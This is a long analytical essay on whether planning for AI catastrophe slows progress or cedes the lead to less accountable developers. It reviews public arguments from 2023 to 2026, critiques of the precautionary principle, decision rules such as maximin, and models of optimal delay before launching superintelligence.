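# Does Planning for AI Catastrophe Slow Progress or Hand the Lead to Less Accountable Developers?

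## The argument and its main terms

AI safety policy is the set of laws, company rules and international agreements that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns very large harms that have not happened yet, such as someone engineering an epidemic with an AI system's help, or people losing control of AI systems. Since 2023 politicians, company heads and researchers have argued in public over how much weight these possibilities deserve. Critics argue that attention to the worst outcomes delays technology that would save lives and raise incomes, and that when careful developers or countries hold back, unaccountable ones move ahead. Defenders reply that accidents, and the rules legislators hurriedly write afterwards, do more damage than modest rules written in advance.

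### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm as severe as mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or human extinction. Writers on AI usually have two causes in mind. People could misuse a capable system, for instance to make a biological weapon, or developers could be unable to stop a system that pursues goals they did not intend. Job losses are also a harm, but the term does not cover them unless they become that severe.

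Worst-case focus means giving priority to the most harmful possible outcomes of AI in decisions about it. A regulator with this focus asks first whether disaster is possible and considers the benefits only after ruling it out. A person can think AI is dangerous without having this focus. For example, a regulator who puts a 5 percent chance on disaster and weighs the expected losses against the expected benefits is doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The closest legal concept to worst-case focus is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm.

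A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A developer can patch a closed model or switch it off, but cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the developer also cannot repair those copies when someone finds a new weakness.

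Accountability means being answerable to someone who can inspect, correct or punish, such as a court, a regulator or voters. It comes in degrees, and each camp accuses the other of lacking it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, says that decisions about humanity's future must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, uses nearly the same words for credentialed experts, calling them "unelected, and unaccountable".

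### The paralysis argument

The complaint about delay has three premises.

1. Warnings of catastrophe shape public opinion and law.
2. Law, together with the caution that warnings instil in companies, delays useful products.
3. The delay costs people more than the harm it avoids.

If all three hold, a worst-case focus leaves people worse off. The cost of delay here means the benefits people lose because a useful technology arrives later. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI that would have saved them was blocked. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces. On that figure, nearly all of the loss from delay falls on the public rather than the companies.

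The third premise is a comparison, so it needs an estimate for each side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical AI would save 100,000 lives a year and a safety rule delays it by six months. The delay leads to 50,000 deaths that the AI would have prevented. The rule prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 50 million people. Bengio accepts the form of this calculation but disputes the inputs. He would accept a slightly later cure for cancer in exchange for better odds of surviving to use it.

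### The displacement argument

The complaint about rivals runs through five steps.

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever any one developer or country decides.
2. Those who heed the warnings slow down.
3. Those who ignore the warnings take the lead.
4. The new leaders are less accountable than the old ones.
5. The outcome is worse than if the careful developers had carried on.

The opening premise is common within the AI industry. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a "collective fatalism" among AI companies, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). He says the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. The rival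 that takes the lead could be a nearby company, a state-backed laboratory abroad or a group that publishes open-weight models, though American critics mostly mean China.

The argument as stated applies to unilateral restraint, where one company or country slows or withholds its AI while rivals make no matching commitment. Most campaigners for a pause ask for a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers or countries slow together under terms each can check. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. To use displacement against that proposal, a critic must also claim that no such treaty would be signed or would hold. Bengio says a workable treaty needs a common interest among the parties and a way to verify compliance. He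 concedes that verification is hard because AI is mostly software, which is easy to alter and hide. But very few firms supply the most advanced chips, and he thinks governments could use that to enforce an agreement.

### The case for early safety standards

Early safety standards are testing, reporting or release requirements that governments or industries set before a catastrophe. The case for them can take the same form.

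1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent it.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of such an accident, so left to compete they take too few precautions.
3. Laws and regulators take years to set up, while AI advances quickly.
4. An accident, plus the rules that legislators write in haste after it, costs more than modest rules written in advance.
5. Modest rules cost too little time, and too little of anyone's lead, to cancel that gain.

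The opening premise holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction-level harm, and argues that people ordinarily take probabilities of that size into account when making decisions. He compares developers' incentives to those of fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He argues that these firms profited from ignoring the harm to everyone else.

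Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both think AI is advancing faster than political institutions can respond. In June 2026, Amodei compared those institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Astral Codex Ten argues that modest rules would have little effect on the American race with China, and roughly estimates the effect of safety advocates' concrete demands at perhaps 1 to 2 percent.

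### How the two criticisms come apart

Either criticism can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose every country signs a treaty to slow AI and keeps to it. There is no displacement, because no developer takes another's place, but patients everywhere wait longer for whatever medicines AI would have helped to find. Delay does the most harm when every country complies.

Now suppose that one company stops and a rival fills the gap within weeks. The benefits arrive at nearly the same time, but the rival now decides what to release and to whom. The faster a substitute appears, the weaker the paralysis argument becomes and the stronger the criticism that caution hands the lead to less accountable developers. A critic who presses both at full strength against the same slowdown therefore needs to explain how both can hold. One possible explanation is that rules might hold up products at home while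 a foreign rival's research continues, so that the home country loses both the benefits and the lead.

People can also accept the displacement argument without believing that AI is safe. The more dangerous they think advanced AI is, the more it matters to them who builds it. Anthropic, a company that publishes at length on catastrophic risk, argued in 2026 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The displacement argument gives someone with that estimate a reason to work at a frontier company.

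### Who has argued what, 2023–2026

The pause letter of March 2023 brought the dispute to wide public attention. Its signatories, 31,810 by the Future of Life Institute's count, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on all key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They cited human cloning as an example of a technology that society had put on hold.

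Andreessen published his manifesto that October. Besides claiming that slowing AI leads to deaths, he attacks the precautionary principle, which he blames for holding back civilian nuclear power, and briefly states the displacement argument: "Technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals". Bengio replied to arguments of this kind in 2024, while he was chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. He calls the rivalry with autocracies a "tragic dilemma" because he too thinks democracies protect human rights better, but he answers that both sides would lose if humans lost control of AI.

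In February 2025 the paralysis argument became the stated position of the United States government. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He added that restriction would unfairly benefit incumbents. This separate charge is close to what economists call regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted the speech with earlier summits, where in its view "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or pause AI. Anthropic responded to the Paris summit by calling for more attention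 to both the democracies' lead and the risks.

Campaigners asked for more in September 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. The statement lists 134,015 signatories.

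A year later, President Trump joined the dispute. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), Trump responded the next day that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Trump made the displacement argument and also denied the danger, but the argument does not depend on that denial.

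His adviser David Sacks instead told the company heads that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Anyone who accepts that somebody will build it anyway would doubt that such an agreement is enough. Superville and Tang write that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger, hoped instead for a mutual slowdown with China.

Amodei shares premises with both camps but belongs to neither. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk whose loudest voices had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that not building AI forfeits its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He still thinks the 2023 pause made little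 sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Some who favour a slowdown distrust Amodei as the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning that race.

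### What would count for or against each premise

Several of these premises depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. There is no record of a catastrophe that a rule prevented or a medicine that it kept people from discovering, so the evidence below is mostly indirect.

| Premise | Facts that would support it | Facts that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| **Paralysis** | | |
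| Warnings shape opinion and law | Legislators cite catastrophe when they pass binding rules | Warnings multiply and few binding rules follow |
| Law and caution delay products | Firms postpone useful products because of safety rules or fears | Releases keep their pace; delays trace to chips, electricity or slow customers |
| Delay costs more than the harm avoided | Large benefits follow soon after release; accidents stay small and reparable | Benefits arrive slowly even without rules; testing catches grave faults |
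| **Displacement** | | |
| Someone will build it anyway | Several independent developers reach each new level within months | Progress depends on a few suppliers or firms that governments can check |
| Those who heed warnings slow down | The developers who warn most release later than they could | They warn and keep racing |
| Others take the lead | A rival overtakes a developer during a pause and stays ahead | Rivals slow down too, or trail too far behind to profit |
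| The new leaders are less accountable | They face weaker courts, regulators and disclosure duties | They face equal or stricter oversight |
| The outcome is worse | Less accountable developers cause more or graver incidents | A slower race lowers the danger whoever leads it |
| **Early standards** | | |
| Catastrophe is possible and prevention unreliable | Systems escape their developers' control, with graver results as capability grows | Control methods keep working on much stronger models |
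| Developers take too few precautions | Firms cut safety work when a rival gains on them | Firms do unprompted what outside evaluators would ask |
| Law moves more slowly than AI | Rules take effect after the models they address are obsolete | Legislators act within months, or AI progress stalls |
| Hasty rules after an accident cost more | Other industries got harsher or worse-aimed rules after disasters | Rules written after accidents worked better because their authors knew what had failed |
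| Modest rules are cheap | Firms comply with little expense or delay | Small firms quit, or leading firms lose months to rivals |

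## When a rule of caution forbids every option

When Vance warned of paralysis in 2025, he meant that rules would hold AI back. Legal scholars and philosophers use the same word for a fault in the reasoning behind some rules of caution. Such a rule can forbid every option, including doing nothing, which leaves anyone who follows it with no way to choose.

### Weak and strong precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments endorsed a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government that accepts this version is still free to decide what to do.

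About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drafted a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Their version calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A similar rule for AI would bar a company from training a frontier model until it had proved the model safe, which no company can currently do.

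The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak version. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he criticizes a strong version, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He assumes that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, so one person's unfounded claim cannot trigger the rule.

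Maximin is a more exact rule, under which the chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate the odds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the drawback with a safe option that yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and a bold option that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the safe option because 6 is better than 5. But if the favourable scenario has a 99 percent chance, the safe option is worth 6.99 on average and the bold one 14.9. The chooser gives up more than half the expected value to avoid a 1 percent chance of getting 5 instead of 6.

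### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein starts from the fact that precautions have consequences too. They can take away benefits. Long trials protect people from unsafe medicines, but they also keep patients waiting for good ones. Precautions can also replace one danger with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. And they cost money, which may harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million, but notes that researchers dispute the link.

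One of his examples is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion allowed more than 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. If every $7 million of expense leads to one death, the expense alone could cause about 30 deaths. Higher costs could also drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic. The strong principle forbids both limits, since the old one might kill 100 people and the new one might kill 30. Any limit in between has the same problem.

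He concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all". This is a different complaint from Vance's. A rule that forbids everything cannot favour delay over speed, so people who use it to justify delay must be applying it to only some of the risks.

Sunstein thinks that is what happens. *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), lists five habits of mind that hide some risks from view:

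- People dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new.
- They trust nature and are suspicious of human inventions.
- They overrate dangers that come easily to mind.
- They dwell on how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.
- They miss the way that a change in one part of a system creates risks elsewhere.

In October 2002, for example, people around Washington, D.C., took extensive precautions against a sniper. Sunstein thinks some of these, such as extra driving, very likely put them in more danger.

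These habits could mislead either side of the AI dispute. Films have made rogue machines familiar, while nobody can picture the particular patient an undiscovered drug would have saved. But a hostile foreign power is also easy to picture, perhaps easier than software that pursues the wrong goal.

### Two catastrophes in one table

Suppose a government must either build advanced AI quickly or hold back. The AI may turn out to be uncontrollable. If it can be controlled, a country without it could be defenceless against a rival that uses it for conquest, or against a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. The values here are invented, and lower numbers are worse.

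| Option | AI is uncontrollable | AI is controllable, and a hostile rival or pandemic strikes | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build quickly | −100 (people lose control of AI) | +20 (AI helps to defeat the threat) | −100 |
| Hold back | −5 (some benefits are lost) | −90 (conquest or mass death) | −90 |

The strong precautionary principle forbids both options. Maximin recommends holding back, but only because loss of control scores ten points lower than conquest. Under maximin, someone who scores conquest at −110, below loss of control, must build quickly, and someone who thinks the two equally bad gets no answer. The probability of either disaster doesn't affect any of these results.

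The −5 also assumes that nobody else builds the uncontrollable system. If a rival builds it, people lose control of AI even if this government holds back, and that entry becomes −100 too. The worst outcomes are then equal, so maximin cannot support unilateral restraint if, as the displacement argument holds, somebody will build the system anyway.

Maximin also can't justify safety standards that make the worst outcome less likely without ruling it out. A third option is for the government to build AI but test it thoroughly. Tests can fail, so the worst outcome is still −100. Even if testing cuts the chance of losing control from one in ten to one in a thousand, maximin ranks this option no higher than building carelessly, because it compares options only by their worst outcomes.

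Applying another cautious rule, minimax regret, to the same numbers leads to the opposite choice. Regret is the gap between what the chooser gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If AI is uncontrollable, building quickly scores −100 where holding back would have scored −5, a regret of 95. If AI is controllable and the threat arrives, holding back scores −90 where building would have scored +20, a regret of 110. The rule therefore favors building quickly, which has the smaller maximum regret. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other. Anyone who appeals to precaution about AI therefore has to say which rule they mean.

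### How defenders of precaution reply

Some defenders say that Sunstein attacks a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that he assumes any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. They reply that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that in many historical cases the danger lay mostly on one side. This reply works well against the arsenic example but is weaker for AI, where each side can point to a severe harm. Steel recognizes the more general problem that a minimum standard of evidence does not help if the harms of the precaution also meet that standard.

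Steel also denies that the weak version is trivial. He thinks it rules out any decision method that scientific doubt can halt. Sunstein himself says that doubt about the harms of tobacco held back a serious public health movement, so the weak version rules out something people have done. In the AI debate, it rules out waiting for proof of catastrophe before acting, but it does not specify which action to take.

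Steel relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

The rule "ban any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe" supports a ban on advanced AI. But a ban could possibly let a hostile rival win, so the same rule also forbids the ban, and the proposal is inconsistent. A narrower rule is "if scientific evidence suggests that a product could cause a catastrophe, test it before release". To show that this rule also forbids what it requires, a critic would need similar evidence that testing could cause a catastrophe. That objection would almost certainly fail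 against a few weeks of testing, but it might succeed against a unilateral halt of several years if there were good evidence that a dangerous rival would take over.

Steel's test is more useful than maximin here because it distinguishes between large and small precautions. It does not settle how much evidence is enough, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too, but they can gather and compare evidence.

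### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin, but only for special cases. He adapts his conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats must also be realistic.

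Gardiner (2004) argues that climate change qualifies because it could cause catastrophes of unknown probability, while stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with a permanent loss of that size, Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

AI probably meets the condition about unreliable probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are speculation presented as numbers. The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees with them about policy. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he argues that experts can make rough estimates from past events, such as the extinctions that humans and invasive species have caused. They can estimate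 the chance of each step towards disaster and multiply the results. He still thinks the odds are uncertain enough to make AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. His first argument weakens his second, because better estimates leave less reason to use a rule that ignores them.

Requiring threats to be realistic does not exclude either side's catastrophe. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or higher, and pandemics and wars of conquest have happened many times.

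Caring little about the gains is a much harder condition to meet. If AI could cure major diseases, few people would be indifferent to losing it for good, but people might accept a short delay if it greatly reduced the chance of catastrophe. Amodei's extra year or two resembles Schelling's two years of postponed income in this way. People with a fatal illness would reasonably object that a cure would then come too late for them.

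The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome. A country that stops alone has no such guarantee, because a rival may keep developing AI. A coordinated slowdown does better because it restrains the rival too, but a pandemic could still arrive before the AI that would have stopped it. A short, coordinated slowdown therefore comes much closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions than a long halt by one country.

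Steel thinks these conditions make maximin correct but unhelpful. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule supports it. Disputes begin when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or may not work, as in most of the argument about AI, and Gardiner's conditions provide no guidance for those cases.

### Sunstein's narrower principles

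In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), another chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein keeps a role for precaution by proposing an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When people face catastrophic risks and cannot assign probabilities to them, he thinks they may do best to eliminate the worst of the worst cases. He is more guarded about this rule in a 2020 article, *Maximin*, where he concludes that it is generally a bad one for regulators because it tends to reduce well-being. He still finds it attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them.

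*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) treats irreversible harm separately. It argues that regulators who do not know how large or likely such a harm is should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later, as investors do when they buy an option. The argument fits the release of model weights well, since a developer can release weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. Waiting means giving up whatever people would have done with the open model in the meantime.

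Sunstein's principle is less helpful for judging a general slowdown, because delay also has irreversible effects. People may die waiting for a treatment, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. The principle still improves on a ban because it requires decision-makers to consider what each choice closes off, and for how long.

### When a tiny probability decides everything

Someone who rejects maximin might turn to expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This takes account of likelihood, but a bad enough outcome can dominate every decision even when it is almost certain not to happen.

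The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives an example. Some people argue that humanity's long-term future will affect septillions of sentient beings (a septillion is a one followed by 24 zeros). On that assumption, an action with a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving one septillion beings would save a thousand lives in expectation, so it would take priority over an action certain to save 900 people now. Pascal's wager is named after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

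One objection is that such wagers compete with others like them. Many religions promise eternal rewards, and there could be a god who punishes believers. Similarly, an AI safety rule might have a one-in-a-sextillion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of starting a chain of events that leads to it. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to say which is larger, so any answer from an expected-value calculation depends on guesses that nobody can defend. The essay adds that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities this small.

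Some defenders of expected value accept its strange results and argue that the alternatives are worse. In one example, a person can trade a guaranteed rescue of 1,000 people for a 90 percent chance of rescuing a million, then trade that for an 81 percent chance of rescuing a billion, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement because it cuts the chance of success by only a tenth and multiplies the number of lives by a thousand. But after about 200 trades, the chance of rescuing anybody is below one in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to explain which trade was the mistake.

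A rule that instead ignores any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion, can miss a large combined risk. A billion independent risks of one in two billion would each fall below that cut-off, but together they carry about a 39 percent chance of disaster.

The case for AI safety does not depend on solving this puzzle. A 5 percent chance of extinction, the median in the survey that Bengio cites, would mean about 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. That is an enormous loss even without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the 5 percent, but the people who gave that answer are not relying on astronomical stakes to make up for a tiny probability.

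Supporters of a particular rule still have to show that it would help. Its benefit is the amount by which it reduces the chance of catastrophe, and that could be only one in a billion even if the chance itself is 5 percent.

### One catastrophe or several

People can give the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two grounds for doing so. People who cannot assign precise probabilities may choose to assume unfavourable ones. People who can assign them may still care more about the worse outcomes, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. People with either attitude can still consider how much a precaution lowers the risk.

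A rule of caution can leave people unable to choose when it counts every catastrophe and treats them all as equally decisive. Considering only one catastrophe gives a clear answer, but the answer may be wrong because of what it leaves out. Tokson, for instance, recommends maximin without considering any catastrophe that regulation might cause. This does little damage to his case for the modest California bill he supports, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, but it would matter much more in an argument for a long halt. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of the AI, in which case nobody wins.

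A rough comparison can include both dangers. Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of losing control by one percentage point and raises the chance of conquest by a tenth of a point. Ignoring the other harms of delay, the rule reduces expected harm unless conquest is more than ten times as bad as losing control. Now suppose a long unilateral halt lowers the chance of losing control by two points but raises the chance of conquest by five. The halt reduces expected harm only if losing control is more than two and a half times as bad as conquest. Given these figures, which are also invented, someone unsure which disaster is worse could reasonably support the testing rule and oppose the halt.

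## What delay costs and when it is worth paying

The most direct harm of delay is that people die before AI can help them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a safety measure that delayed it by a year would need benefits that outweigh tens of millions of deaths. Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate when such a delay is justified. Their answers differ mainly because they disagree about whose interests count, how much a longer or richer life is worth, and how much researchers would learn in the extra time.

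### Launch now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, L₁ the number they would have after a successful launch, and p the chance that the launch kills everyone. Never launching gives people L₀ years. Launching gives them L₁ years with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which averages (1 − p)L₁. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

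p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the same risk of dying as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent, so a launch with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy.

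The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI cured some diseases but did nothing about ageing, and so added only 20 years to life expectancy, the threshold would be 33 percent, still far above the 5 percent median in the survey Bengio cites.

Hardly anyone in the policy debate wants to prevent superintelligence forever. Even the 2025 statement calling for a ban set conditions for lifting it. Most proposals would delay the technology, which sacrifices much less than giving it up for good.

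### What a year of waiting has to achieve

Suppose that a share m of people die each year and that a successful launch would save nearly all of them. If the launch happens now, a share 1 − p of the people now alive survive to benefit. If it happens in a year, a share 1 − m survive the wait, and the risk has meanwhile fallen to some lower number p′, so the share who benefit is (1 − m)(1 − p′). Waiting is better when this second share is larger, which works out to

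p − p′ > m(1 − p)/(1 − m).

About 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so m is about 0.8 percent. If p is 20 percent, waiting a year saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points. During that year 62 million people die, but on average a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay leads to about 50 million additional deaths. Lowering the risk to eight billion people by 0.65 points saves about as many lives.

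Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, researchers need to remove only about 3 percent of it in a year to justify waiting. At 5 percent they need to remove about 15 percent of it, and at 1 percent they need to remove four fifths. Below 0.8 percent, waiting a year can't be justified, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer people than would die because of the delay. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is that unlikely has good reason to accept the paralysis argument. But at a risk of 20 percent, Amodei's two extra years are worth taking if they would lower it by more than 1.3 percentage points, and he expects them to lower it by much more.

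The formula also assumes that AI would prevent nearly every death. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the required fall from 20 percent would be 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.65. A lag between launch and cure makes less difference, since delaying the launch by a year would still delay the cures by a year.

### How long the wait should be

Bostrom also calculates the best length of delay. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year and that everyone faces a constant chance of dying until the launch. Waiting then keeps paying until the risk has fallen to

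(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. (Removing a fraction g of the risk each year gives r = −ln(1 − g), so 10 percent a year is an r of about 0.105.) The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | 1% of risk removed per year | 10% per year | 50% per year | 90% per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
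| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait captures most of the gain when research is very fast. If research is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace.

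Bostrom then varies the assumptions. With 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, for example, the best delay was eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life at 3 percent a year, because the distant centuries they stand to gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the best delay falls to zero.

People may also value each extra year of life less as the years accumulate. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, which makes the recommended delays somewhat longer. The same curve lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

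The assumed death rate makes a bigger difference in this example. A constant rate of 1 in 40 is 2.5 percent a year, but only about 0.8 percent of people die each year, because the world's population is fairly young. Bostrom's model therefore overstates deaths during a short pause by a factor of about three. Using 0.8 percent in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to nearly 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

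Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest just after advanced AI is developed. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

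In another version, the developer does not know how dangerous the system is but can run imperfect tests. The best policy is to let the test results determine the launch date. The developer usually launches within a year or two, and waits longer if the system keeps failing. This favors release standards over a fixed-length moratorium, provided that whoever runs the tests is willing to act on a failure.

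### Who counts

All of these figures count only people now alive. Suppose instead that, if humanity survives, F people will live in the future for each person alive today, and that a year's delay does not change their number. A year's wait then pays if

p − p′ > m(1 − p)/(1 − m + F).

If we count ten future people for each living one, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay, starting from 20 percent, falls from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.06. With a thousand, it is about 0.0006. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom himself valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. By that estimate, a cut of that size would justify a year's delay despite the 62 million deaths during it.

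Numbers this small raise the problem of tiny probabilities again, and they also leave out other dangers. If nuclear war or a pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity, and a successful launch would remove that danger, then a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.08 percentage points, no matter how many future people we count.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly objects to Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. He also complains that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people care about what happens after they die, and he thinks almost nobody would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, but only for those now alive, and argues that it roughly cancels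 out because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live.

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A patient chooses to have surgery, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everybody. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This seems right as a criticism of the surgery comparison, though the people who would die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have more reason than the young and comfortable to want an early launch, and a majority could outvote them.

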